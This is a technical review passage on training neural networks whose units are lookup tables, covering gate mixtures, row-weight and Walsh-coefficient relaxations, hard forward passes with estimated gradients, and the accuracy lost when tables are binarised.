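# Training neural networks whose units are lookup tables: relaxation, enumeration and fixing tables after training

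## What a table-valued unit is and three ways to obtain one

A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which computes an output from several inputs and passes it on. A standard unit multiplies each input by a learned real number (a weight), adds the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A table-valued unit instead has a few inputs that can each take only a small number of values, and it looks up its output in a table that has a row for every combination of those values. Engineers adopted these units mainly because lookups are fast and need little hardware. The table is also a finite list of everything the unit can do, so a person or a program can go through all of it.

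Lookup tables are hard to train because neural networks learn through small adjustments to real numbers, and a stored bit can only be 0 or 1. Researchers get around this in three ways, which differ in how stable the training is, how accurate the finished network is, and what kind of table they produce.

The smallest interesting case has two binary inputs, A and B. They have four combinations, so the table has four rows with one output bit in each:

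| A | B | AND | OR | XOR | A implies B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the four right-hand columns is the truth table of one complete unit. Each of a column's four rows can hold a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible columns. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, list all of them: the familiar gates and their negations, two constants, and four units that copy or invert one input. A network made only of these two-input units is called a logic gate network. A single neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold cannot compute XOR. Aleksander, De Gregorio and colleagues (2009), in *A brief introduction to Weightless Neural Systems*, point out that a table stores XOR as easily as any other function, and that a table with n inputs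 can imitate any threshold neuron with n inputs.

### Rows, tables and fan-in

A unit's fan-in is the number of inputs it reads. A table with n binary inputs has 2^n rows, and each row can hold 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) possible tables. Three inputs give 8 rows and 256 possible tables, and six give 64 rows and about 1.8 × 10^19 possible tables. With 32 inputs, a table would need more than four billion rows. If a unit instead reads F inputs of β bits each, its address has βF bits and its table has 2^(βF) rows. *LogicNets* (Umuroglu, Akhauri and colleagues, 2020) works through an example with six inputs of two bits each, which gives a 12-bit address and 4,096 rows.

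This growth forces table networks to be sparse. Each unit reads only a handful of the previous layer's outputs, whereas units in ordinary networks often read all of them. In many designs, these connections are chosen at random before training and never change.

A table is far more flexible, though, than a weighted neuron with the same few inputs. *Differentiable Weightless Neural Networks* (Bacellar, Susskind and colleagues, 2024) compares the two by VC dimension, the largest number of input points on which a unit can produce every possible pattern of outputs. With n inputs, the VC dimension is 2^n for a table and n + 1 for a weighted neuron, so with six inputs it is 64 for the table and 7 for the neuron. The drawback is that a table's rows are independent, so a training example that changes one row does not change its neighbours unless the training method is designed to do this. Bacellar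 and colleagues report that even their very small networks sometimes memorise the training data perfectly.

### Bits in, scores out

Most data do not arrive as bits, and a common way to convert them is the thermometer code. It uses thresholds t₁ < t₂ < … < t_z to replace a number q with z bits, where the i-th bit is 1 exactly when q > tᵢ. For some of their networks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, Petersen and colleagues used the thresholds 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for each colour value, so a value of 0.6 becomes 1, 1, 0.

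The code needs more bits than ordinary binary, since z bits distinguish only z + 1 levels instead of 2^z. Its advantage is that a step to a neighbouring level always flips exactly one bit, whereas in ordinary binary the step from 3 (011) to 4 (100) flips three. The thresholds may be equally spaced or placed at quantiles of the training data. *BitLogic* (Bührer, Plesner and colleagues, 2026), a framework for training many kinds of table network under one procedure, offers both options. A value that exceeds 0.75 must also exceed 0.25, so a unit that reads the bits for both thresholds has a row that no input ever reaches. The output of this "don't-care" row can be chosen freely, which matters later when the tables have to be turned into rules.

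The final layer also produces bits, and one bit per class would not give a graded prediction. Each class is therefore assigned a group of final units, and its score is the number of ones in that group. The class with the highest score is the prediction. In an example from Petersen and colleagues, 1,000 final units are divided among ten classes, so each class gets 100 units.

This kind of counting dates from the start of the field. In *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine*, Bledsoe and Browning (1959) projected letters and digits onto a grid of 10 by 15 photocells and grouped the 150 cells into 75 random pairs. Each pair has four possible states, so the machine kept 75 tables of four rows for every character. To teach it the letter I, they showed it an I and wrote a 1 into the row each pair addressed in the tables for I. To read an unknown character, the machine counted how many of the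 75 addressed rows held a 1 for each candidate.

Their results show why fan-in matters. When the machine learned five hand-printed alphabets separately, it recognised an average of 56.12% of characters with single cells (n = 1) and 54.01% with pairs. When it learned all five together, single cells fell to 46.42% and pairs rose to 67.63%. As a letter shifts about, a single cell is sometimes light and sometimes dark, so its table soon fills with ones and no longer discriminates, while for a pair some combinations never occur. One table over all 150 cells would need 2^150 rows and would recognise only images identical to those it had stored. *WISARD* (Aleksander, Thomas and Bowden, 1984) describes an industrial recognition machine from the same line of work, with one bank of tables for each class.

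### Why backpropagation fails

Writing ones into memory works because every table feeds directly into the count for a known class, so the example's label determines where to write. This no longer holds with a second layer of tables on top, because the data don't specify what an intermediate table should output. Bacellar and colleagues note that early attempts at several layers relied on elaborate backward searches, which were impractical for all but very simple datasets.

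Backpropagation solves the problem for ordinary networks. It computes the derivative of the loss (a number that measures the error) with respect to each weight by multiplying the derivatives along the path from that weight to the output. Gradient descent then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose one tries this on a table. Give each row a real number s, and let the row output y = 1 if s > 0 and y = 0 otherwise. Raising s from −0.8 to −0.7 leaves y at 0, and the loss does not move. The output is constant on either side of zero and jumps at zero itself, so dy/ds is 0 everywhere except at a single point, where it does not exist. By the chain rule,

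dL/ds = (dL/dy) · (dy/ds) = (dL/dy) · 0 = 0,

and s stays where it is however wrong the output may be. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, make the same observation about any unit with a hard binary output: its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradients never flow. The layers underneath suffer too, because their gradients would have to pass through it.

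*Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) identifies two obstacles that gradient-based training of logic gates must overcome: a gate is a discrete function of its inputs, and the choice of gate is also discrete. Methods that need no gradient, such as evolutionary search, avoid both obstacles, but Petersen and colleagues judge them infeasible beyond small models.

Relaxation replaces the discrete quantities with continuous ones during training. If the inputs a and b are probabilities between 0 and 1, AND can become the product ab, which matches all four rows of AND when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. At a = 0.9 and b = 0.8 the product is 0.72, and its derivative with respect to a is 0.8, so training has a nonzero gradient to propagate. The choice of table also becomes continuous, as a weighted average over candidate tables with weights that training can adjust. Running a network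 in this form is called a soft forward pass. The drawback is that the units exchange fractions, so the trained network is not yet a network of tables. The difference in performance between the relaxed network and the discrete one made from it is called the discretisation gap.

The straight-through estimator computes the hard 0 or 1 in the forward pass, but uses the gradient of a continuous substitute in the backward pass. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a heuristic and credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. In the example above, one could set dy/ds to 1. If a larger output would lower the loss, training then raises s step by step until it crosses zero and the row flips to 1. The estimator is biased, meaning that on average it does not equal the true gradient. Bengio and colleagues show that it at least has the right sign for a single layer, but this result does not extend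 to deeper networks.

### Direct learning, enumeration and fixing after training

Direct learning treats the table's contents as trainable parameters. One version trains a weight for every possible table, which is practical for the 16 two-input gates but impractical for six inputs. Another trains one number per row, or 64 numbers for six inputs. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026) uses the second version and writes the lookup as a differentiable formula that selects among the entries. Bacellar and colleagues also train one number per row, but they use a hard lookup in the forward pass and estimate the gradient from how the output would change at other addresses.

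Enumeration computes a unit's table after training by running the unit on every possible input combination and recording the outputs. In LogicNets, the standard example, Umuroglu and colleagues use units that have ordinary real-valued weights inside but read and emit only a few bits. In their six-input example, a 64-bit table replaces ten 32-bit numbers (six weights and four parameters of a normalising step) and computes exactly the same function. The real-valued interior has usable gradients, but low-bit networks typically need the straight-through estimator for the rounding at each unit's inputs and outputs. Enumeration therefore confines the gradient problem to the rounding without removing it. Bacellar and colleagues object that a weighted neuron can produce only a small share of the tables its inputs allow. Later designs address this by putting a polynomial or a small network inside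 the unit.

Fixing after training means setting the tables once the network is trained, in a step that can change what the network computes. One example is NullaNet, a 2018 method described in *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* (Guo, 2025). It starts from a trained network with binary activations in which each neuron has too many inputs for a full table. NullaNet therefore samples the table, marks the remaining rows as don't-cares, and lets a logic simplifier fill those in with whatever values give the smallest circuit. On an input outside the sample, the simplified unit may give a different output from the neuron it replaced.

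Enumeration and fixing both produce their tables after training, but enumeration preserves the trained unit's function exactly, while fixing may not. Enumeration records every row of a unit whose inputs and outputs are already discrete, so the table computes the same function as the unit. NullaNet is a case of fixing because it records only some of the rows, although its neurons also have discrete inputs and outputs. In other cases of fixing, the trained unit has continuous inputs and outputs, so any table can only approximate it.

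Many methods fit more than one of these categories. For example, a relaxed network that is rounded to hard tables at the end combines direct learning with fixing after training. *LUTNet* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2019), an early gradient-trained design, replaced the multiplications of a binarised network with K-input tables. It trained 2^K real parameters for each table through an interpolating polynomial and used their signs as the table's contents. Petersen and colleagues (2022) trained differentiable logic gate networks with weighted averages over the 16 gates, then kept only the most probable gate in each unit. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, they found a discretisation gap below 0.1%, which they attributed to most units having settled on one gate by themselves. MNIST is an easy dataset, so this gap may not be typical.

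The finished units look alike whichever route produced them. Bührer and colleagues stress that the gradient-trained methods all produce truth tables in the same format but differ in how the optimisation behaves and which tables it can reach.

### Why interpretability researchers care

Almost all of this work aimed to increase speed or reduce energy use. Interpretability researchers, who try to establish what a trained network computes, have a different reason to be interested in tables. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, complain that what traditional networks learn "cannot be inspected, verified or extracted". A six-input table has 64 rows, and reading them all answers any question about the unit's output, including whether it is ever 1 when the third input is 0. Testing a real-valued unit on a sample of inputs leaves its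 behavior on the others unchecked.

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) gives a further motive, which is that networks trained by gradient descent can fit their data, or exploit a statistical shortcut, without recovering the rule behind the task. It therefore builds networks from components that can be read as logical formulas. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) replaces parts of an existing network with frozen logic circuits, working from the output downward while the part below adapts to them.

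However, inspecting every row of a unit's table is not enough to understand the network. A table deep in the network reads bits output by other tables, so we can interpret its rows only as well as we can interpret those bits. There are also many units to interpret, since even the smaller of the two MNIST networks that Petersen and colleagues trained has 48,000 gates.

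## Learning tables by relaxation: weights on gates and weights on entries

Relaxation makes both a unit's inputs and its choice of table continuous. The main methods handle fractional inputs in much the same way, but differ in whether the trainable numbers represent whole gates, single rows of the table, or coefficients of a polynomial.

### A weight for every gate

Petersen and colleagues treat a fractional input as the probability that the bit is 1. Each gate then outputs the probability that its result is 1, assuming its two inputs are independent. AND becomes ab, as in the earlier example. XOR gives 1 for (1, 0), which has probability a(1 − b), and for (0, 1), which has probability (1 − a)b, so it becomes their sum, a + b − 2ab. OR becomes a + b − ab, and "A implies B" becomes 1 − a + ab. All 16 formulas agree with their truth tables when the inputs are 0 or 1.

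These formulas give a gate a derivative with respect to its inputs, but they leave nothing to train, since each gate is still a fixed function. Petersen and colleagues therefore store 16 real numbers in each unit, w₀ to w₁₅, one for each gate. The softmax function turns them into positive shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(wᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ)

The unit's output is the weighted sum of all 16 gates:

y = Σᵢ pᵢ · fᵢ(a, b)

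Suppose training has put a share of 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR, with practically nothing on the other gates. On the input (1, 0), AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the unit outputs 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.4. Rounding then keeps only AND, and the same input gives 0:

| A | B | AND | OR | 0.6 AND + 0.4 OR | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
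| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Units in the next layer were trained with an input of 0.4 and now receive 0. This is the discretisation gap for a single unit, and it disappears if the unit settles on one gate before training ends. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) avoids the mixture in the forward pass by training with a straight-through estimator.

The gradient for a gate's weight shows how the unit settles. Differentiating the softmax gives

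∂y/∂wᵢ = pᵢ · (fᵢ − y)

On the input (1, 0) this is 0.6 · (0 − 0.4) = −0.24 for AND and 0.4 · (1 − 0.4) = 0.24 for OR. If a larger output would lower the loss, training lowers the weight on AND and raises the weight on OR by the same amount. Because of the factor pᵢ, a gate with a tiny share receives a tiny gradient, so its share recovers slowly. Petersen and colleagues also tried giving each unit fewer candidate gates, but the full set of 16 did better in every setting.

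With four inputs, a weight for every possible table is already impractical:

| Inputs | Rows in the table | Weights, one per possible table | Weights, one per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 2^64 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19 | 64 |

A four-input unit would train 65,536 weights, one for each candidate table, to choose a single 16-bit table. At four bytes per weight, one six-input unit would need about 74 exabytes of memory, and each forward pass would have to evaluate every candidate.

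Even at two inputs, most of the weights are redundant. The mixture of 0.6 AND and 0.4 OR equals 0.6ab + 0.4(a + b − ab) = 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.2ab. A unit with weights of 0.4 on "copy A", 0.4 on "copy B" and 0.2 on AND therefore computes the same function for all inputs, although its largest weights are on the two copy gates instead of AND. The rest of the network uses only the unit's values on the four rows of its table, and the 16 weights can represent those values in infinitely many ways. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, attribute much of the trouble with training gate mixtures, both weak gradients and poor rounding, to this redundancy.

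### A weight for every row

The obvious remedy is to train the row values themselves. Write ω₀₀, ω₀₁, ω₁₀ and ω₁₁ for the values stored in the four rows, each now a real number between 0 and 1. For soft inputs a and b, the output is

y = (1 − a)(1 − b) · ω₀₀ + (1 − a)b · ω₀₁ + a(1 − b) · ω₁₀ + ab · ω₁₁

Each row value is multiplied by an address weight, which measures how closely the inputs match that row. When a and b are each 0 or 1, one address weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the formula returns the stored value as a lookup would. For inputs between 0 and 1, the formula interpolates, and it is linear in each input when the other is fixed. The same expression is the equation of a multiplexer, a circuit that uses a few selector bits to pass on one of many stored bits.

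For n inputs, with u running over all 2^n rows and uᵢ standing for the i-th bit of row u, the formula becomes

y = Σᵤ ωᵤ · Πᵢ xᵢ^(uᵢ) · (1 − xᵢ)^(1 − uᵢ)

The product contains xᵢ where the row has a 1 and 1 − xᵢ where it has a 0. Rüttgers and colleagues apply this formula to two-input gates. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* and *FPGN* (Liang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) apply it to tables with up to six inputs.

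As an example, take the row values 0.1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and feed the unit a = 0.9 and b = 0.2:

| Row | Address weight | Row value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 01 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.7 | 0.504 |
| 11 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.036 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.564 |

Rounding each row at 0.5 gives 0, 1, 1, 0, which is XOR. Rüttgers and colleagues prove that rounding row by row gives the hard table closest to the soft one, under any of the usual measures of distance. The outputs of the soft and hard units can still differ considerably. If the inputs 0.9 and 0.2 are also rounded, to 1 and 0, the unit's output changes from 0.564 to 1.

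The address weights can serve as probabilities because they are the terms in the expansion of ((1 − a) + a)((1 − b) + b), so they always sum to 1. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* shows that the output is the expected value of the stored entry when each input is an independent random bit. The formulas for the 16 gates also assume independent inputs, an assumption that often fails in a real network. Suppose both inputs of an XOR unit are copies of one bit whose relaxed value is 0.5. Their XOR is 0 whether that bit is rounded to 0 or 1, but the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 · 0.25 = 0.5. Inputs that share more distant ancestors in the network cause milder versions of the same error.

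#### The gradients

Since the output is a weighted sum of the rows, the derivative with respect to a row is simply its address weight:

∂y/∂ω₁₀ = a(1 − b) = 0.72

The other three rows in the example have derivatives of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.18, so one training example adjusts every row, and the row that best matches the inputs changes most. A hard lookup would have adjusted only row 10. Tables are prone to memorising because their rows learn independently, and soft inputs weaken that independence because neighbouring rows learn partly from the same examples. In the first layer, however, the inputs are usually exact bits, so only the addressed row learns.

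For an input, the derivative is

∂y/∂a = (1 − b)(ω₁₀ − ω₀₀) + b(ω₁₁ − ω₀₁)

Each bracketed difference is the change in the stored value when A flips from 0 to 1 while B stays fixed. The derivative for a is the average of these changes, weighted by how likely B is to be 0 or 1. In the example, it is 0.8 · 0.6 + 0.2 · (−0.6) = 0.36. The derivative for b is 0.1 · 0.7 + 0.9 · (−0.5) = −0.38. Raising a would raise the output and raising b would lower it, which is how XOR behaves near the corner (1, 0). Backpropagation passes these derivatives to the layer below. In a six-input table, the derivative for one input averages 32 such differences, and if the rows are still random, positive and negative differences largely cancel.

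#### Keeping the rows between 0 and 1

Gradient descent can push an unconstrained row value below 0 or above 1, and the output is then no longer a valid probability. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* reports that clamping the values to this range seemed crucial for stable training of tables with many inputs. A smoother solution is to train an unrestricted number W for each row and pass it through the sigmoid function σ(W) = 1/(1 + e^(−W)), which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

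Rüttgers and colleagues got slightly better results with a rescaled sine, 0.5 + 0.5 sin W, than with the sigmoid. They also had to switch off weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero, because W = 0 gives a row value of 0.5 and so weight decay keeps rows undecided. Liang and colleagues start training with values of W clustered around −1 and +1. They describe this as a compromise, because values near zero weaken the gradients through the product formula and values far from zero lie where the sigmoid is flat.

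#### What changing the weights achieves

For two-input gates, row weights cut the trainable numbers per unit from 16 to 4 and can still represent every gate. Rüttgers and colleagues compared both versions on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. The gate mixture reached its best accuracy after 222,000 training steps, and the row version passed that accuracy after 26,000. The network was 20 times as deep as the original design, and gate mixtures do particularly badly at that depth, so a shallower network would probably gain less. Each step was also faster, with a backward pass up to 1.86 times as fast, but this advantage faded with the large batches that people normally train on.

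Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues made the same comparison on MNIST, with fixed random connections, in *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026). Their best gate-mixture network scored 97.92% and their best network of two-input tables 98.09%, both with 48,000 units. On a test set of 10,000 images, the sampling error of each figure is about 0.3 points, so the difference could be chance. At two inputs, then, the stronger reason to use row weights is that training needs fewer resources, rather than that accuracy improves. The larger advantage of row weights is that they remain practical at four or six inputs, though 2^n growth eventually makes them impractical too.

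### A weight for every Walsh coefficient

A table can also be written as a polynomial whose coefficients describe the role of each input. Gerlach, Våge and colleagues (2025), in *WARP-LUTs*, train these coefficients instead of the rows. They first recode every bit so that 0 becomes −1 and 1 becomes +1. For soft inputs this means replacing a with A′ = 2a − 1 and b with B′ = 2b − 1. A two-input unit then computes

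ℓ = c₀ + c₁A′ + c₂B′ + c₃A′B′

and outputs y = σ(ℓ/τ), where the temperature τ is a positive number that sets how sharply the sigmoid switches from 0 to 1. In the finished network only the sign of ℓ counts. A positive sign means 1 and a negative sign means 0.

The coefficient c₀ expresses a general tendency towards 1 or 0, c₁ and c₂ the influence of each input alone, and c₃ the interaction between them. Some familiar gates look like this:

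| Gate | c₀ | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | −½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| OR | ½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| A implies B | ½ | −½ | ½ | ½ |

XOR consists of interaction alone, since neither input says anything about the output without the other. With n inputs there is one coefficient for every subset S of the inputs:

ℓ(x) = Σ_S c_S · Π_(i in S) (2xᵢ − 1)

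This again gives 2^n numbers. A six-input unit has one constant, six coefficients for single inputs, 15 for pairs, and 42 for larger groups. Mathematicians call this expansion the Walsh–Hadamard transform.

Coefficients and rows convert into each other by adding and subtracting. To get a coefficient from a table, write the row values on the scale from −1 to +1, multiply each by the sign that the coefficient's product takes in that row, and average. The row values of the earlier example, 0.1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, become −0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.6. The product A′B′ is +1, −1, −1 and +1 in the four rows, so

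c₃ = (−0.8 − 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.6) / 4 = −0.6

The other coefficients are c₀ = −0.1, c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 0.1. The large negative interaction shows that the unit is an imperfect XOR. Substituting a row's signs into the polynomial recovers that row's original value. For row 10, A′ = 1 and B′ = −1, which gives −0.1 + 0 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.4. The signs of the four rows' values are −, +, +, −, which is XOR again.

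However, a Walsh unit behaves differently from a row-weight unit on fractional inputs. The row method squashes every row into the range 0 to 1 and then averages, whereas WARP averages first and squashes the result. For inputs 0.9 and 0.2, a finished XOR table gives 0.74 under row interpolation. Under WARP, ℓ = −(0.8 · −0.6) = 0.48, so the output with τ = 0.1 is σ(4.8) ≈ 0.99. A low temperature can restore nearly binary values at each layer even when the inputs have moved towards 0.5, but it also flattens the sigmoid over most of its input range, which makes the gradient small there.

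Gerlach and colleagues tested two-input units on CIFAR-10. Their version of a large published network had 5.12 million trainable parameters, compared with 20.48 million for the gate mixture. It reached a comparable final accuracy, and each training step took about a third as long. Row weights also reduce the number of parameters by a factor of four.

Gerlach, Gerlach and colleagues (2026), in *WARP Logic Neural Networks*, extended the method to four and six inputs. They prove that any representation of all Boolean functions needs at least as many parameters as WARP uses. Row weights use the same number, so the theorem shows an advantage for WARP only over gate mixtures. The paper recodes 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, which reverses some signs from the earlier WARP paper, so XOR, for example, now has c₃ = +1.

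The later experiments on CIFAR-10 kept the total number of connections constant by using half as many units with four inputs, and a third as many with six, as with two. All three sizes reached similar accuracy after rounding, with six inputs slightly behind. The researchers had not tuned the temperature for each size, so the results do not show which fan-in is best. Plain soft training gave the best accuracy before rounding, but its discretisation gap widened during training, especially for larger tables. Adding random noise to the units during training reduced the gap.

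A second experiment replaced a tree of two-input gates over 16 inputs with a tree of four-input tables. The tree of tables had 80 trainable numbers, compared with 240 for the gate mixture, and ended slightly more accurate. It learned more slowly, which the paper attributes to the larger discretisation gap.

### What binarising the rows costs

Mommen and colleagues give the most detailed account of what happens to six-input tables when their learned rows become bits. They started from an earlier version of the row method, described in *Inter-patient ECG Arrhythmia Classification with LGNs and LUTNs* (2026), which binarised a network one layer at a time. With 2,000 six-input tables per layer on MNIST, that version gave no meaningful results for networks of five or more layers. They suspected this was because nothing kept the weights in a small range and the binarisation step had no derivative.

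Their new version stores each row as σ(βW), where β is a number shared by all rows. The weights W start at random between −1 and 1. β grows in the second half of training, which makes the sigmoid steeper. A row with W = 0.5 has the value 0.62 when β = 1 and 0.99 when β = 10. A row with W = −0.05 still has the value 0.38 when β = 10, so rows with weights near zero are the last to harden to 0 or 1. All layers harden together, and training was up to 13.6 times faster than before, partly because the researchers also rewrote the calculation as matrix multiplications.

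If an input combination never occurs in training, its row in a first-layer table has an address weight of zero on every example, so its W never changes. The growing β then turns the random starting value into a definite 0 or 1. A corner pixel of an MNIST image is almost always dark, so a six-input table with such a pixel as an input has 32 rows whose bits were set by chance. Someone reading the finished table can't distinguish these don't-care rows from the learned ones.

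#### Larger tables and fixed connections

With fixed random connections, larger tables helped shallow networks. With 2,000 six-input tables per layer, networks of one, two and three layers scored 94.6%, 97.7% and 98.2%. With 8,000 two-input tables per layer, they scored 91.5%, 94.6% and 96.6%. Mommen and colleagues point out that the six-input layers had fewer connections, 12,000 against 16,000. But they also had four times as many trainable rows, 128,000 against 32,000, so the comparison does not show that six-input tables make better use of a given number of parameters.

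A larger fan-in does not help on every task. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* tested units with two, four and six inputs on heartbeat recordings from patients who were absent from the training data. The best accuracies were 94.41%, 94.26% and 94.24%, respectively. Labeling every heartbeat normal would score 89.81%.

The two-input networks on MNIST lost no accuracy when the number of layers increased from three to six. The six-input networks also kept their accuracy while their table entries were real numbers, but after binarisation their accuracy fell as the number of layers grew. Mommen and colleagues conclude that the number of inputs per table is the main cause of this growing gap between accuracy before and after binarisation.

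#### Learned connections

Random wiring may give a table uninformative inputs, so Mommen and colleagues also trained the connections. Each input of a table has a pool of candidate outputs from the previous layer. A softmax assigns shares to the candidates, much as the gate mixture assigns shares to gates, and only the candidate with the largest share remains after training. The pool held 8 candidates, 16 candidates, or the entire previous layer. For a hidden layer of 2,000 six-input tables, using the entire previous layer requires 24 million connection weights, compared with 128,000 row weights. The finished network contains none of these connection weights.

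Learning the connections made small networks much more accurate. A single layer of 2,000 six-input tables scored 94.6% with fixed wiring and 98.0% when each input's connection was learned from 8 candidates. One layer of 8,000 logic gates with fully trained connections scored 98.45%, about the same as the 98.47% that Petersen and colleagues reached with 384,000 gates and random wiring.

The following table gives the MNIST accuracy of the six-input networks in per cent. "Soft" means that the connections were final but the rows were still real numbers, and "hard" means that the connections were final and the rows were bits.

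| Layers | 8 candidates, soft | 8 candidates, hard | 16 candidates, soft | 16 candidates, hard | All candidates, soft | All candidates, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| 3 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 98.2 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 95.9 |
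| 6 | 99.1 | 96.8 | 99.1 | 96.6 | 99.2 | 93.7 |

Binarising lowers accuracy by 0.1 points with one layer and by 5.5 points with six layers and all candidates, where the share of misread digits rises from 0.8% to 6.3%. Soft accuracy barely changes after the second layer, so someone who used it to choose a design would have no reason to avoid the six-layer network, which is the worst of the 18 once its rows are bits. The best binarised network has only two layers. The researchers' error margins of 0.2 to 0.5 points reflect the size of the test set and do not cover differences between training runs, but the decline with depth is too large and regular for sampling error to explain.

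Choosing the wiring from all candidates gives the best hard accuracy in networks with one or two layers, but the worst in networks with four or more.

#### An unexplained gap

Mommen and colleagues observed that the rows do not move to 0 or 1 by themselves, which is why β has to force them. The difference between the soft network and its binarised copy is largest before the forcing begins, then shrinks, mainly because the soft network gets worse. They tried a straight-through estimator from the start, in the middle and at the end of training, but none of these removed the gap. A higher learning rate, which had helped their logic gate networks, made the table networks worse.

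Part of the reason may be that soft tables can output more than one bit. When its inputs are exact bits, a soft table in the first layer outputs the value of the addressed row, so it can send the next layer up to 64 different real numbers if it has six inputs, but only four if it has two. Later layers could learn to depend on these gradations, which binarisation then erases. This explanation would fit the finding that the gap grows with fan-in, but Mommen and colleagues did not test it.

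Other designs also have this difficulty. *ResoLUT* (2026) identifies depth as the obstacle that has kept logic networks behind conventional ones, and part of its evidence is that the discretisation gap grows with depth. Mommen and colleagues do not identify the cause in deep six-input networks. They write that finding it will require studying how the gradients behave during training, and they suggest trying a different binarisation method or hardening only some of the rows at a time.

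## Running hard tables in training and estimating the gradient

With a hard forward pass, each unit outputs a bit during training, as it will in the finished network, so later layers cannot learn to depend on fractional outputs. The loss measures the discrete network's errors, but the backward pass needs an estimated gradient.

### One gate forward, sixteen gates backward

In a logic gate network, a hard forward pass runs only the gate with the largest weight in each unit. The backward pass uses the gradient of the 16-gate mixture. Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, writes the gradient for the weight of gate j as

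∂L/∂wⱼ = δ · pⱼ · (fⱼ − ȳ) / τ

As before, pⱼ is gate j's share and fⱼ is its output. The mixture's output is ȳ, and δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's output. The temperature τ, which divides the weights before the softmax, is 1 for now. Soft and hard training use the same formula, but soft training computes δ at the mixture's output and hard training computes it at the selected gate's output.

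The earlier soft unit, with a share of 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR, outputs 0.4 for the input (1, 0). Suppose this output suits the rest of the network best, so that the loss is (y − 0.4)². Then δ is 0, and training leaves the unit unchanged. Kim uses the term hedging for this case, in which the mixture does well although neither gate would on its own. Rounding to AND later changes the output to 0 and raises the loss to 0.16.

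The hard unit outputs 0 from the start, so δ = 2 · (0 − 0.4) = −0.8. The gradient for OR is −0.8 · 0.4 · (1 − 0.4) = −0.192, so training raises the weight on OR. If that weight exceeds the weight on AND, the output jumps to 1, δ becomes 1.2, and training lowers the weight on OR again. The unit cannot output 0.4 with any weights, so the layers above have to adapt to an output of 0 or 1.

The example also shows the estimator's bias. AND is the better gate, with a loss of 0.16 against 0.36 for OR, yet a gradient step from AND moves towards OR. This happens because the estimate uses the slope of the loss at 0 and does not account for how far the output will jump. A hard forward pass therefore ensures that training and final use match, but training may still fail to find good gates.

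### What the backward temperature does

Dividing all of a unit's weights by the same positive number τ does not change which weight is largest. In hard training, τ therefore affects the gradient but not the forward pass. In soft training, τ also changes the mixture that the unit outputs in the forward pass.

Consider a unit with a weight of 2 on AND, 1 on OR and 0 on each of the other 14 gates, again with the input (1, 0). AND outputs 0 and OR outputs 1. The last two columns give the gradient as a multiple of δ:

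| τ | Share of AND | Share of OR | Gradient for OR | Gradient for a zero-weight gate that outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.00000002 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.067 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

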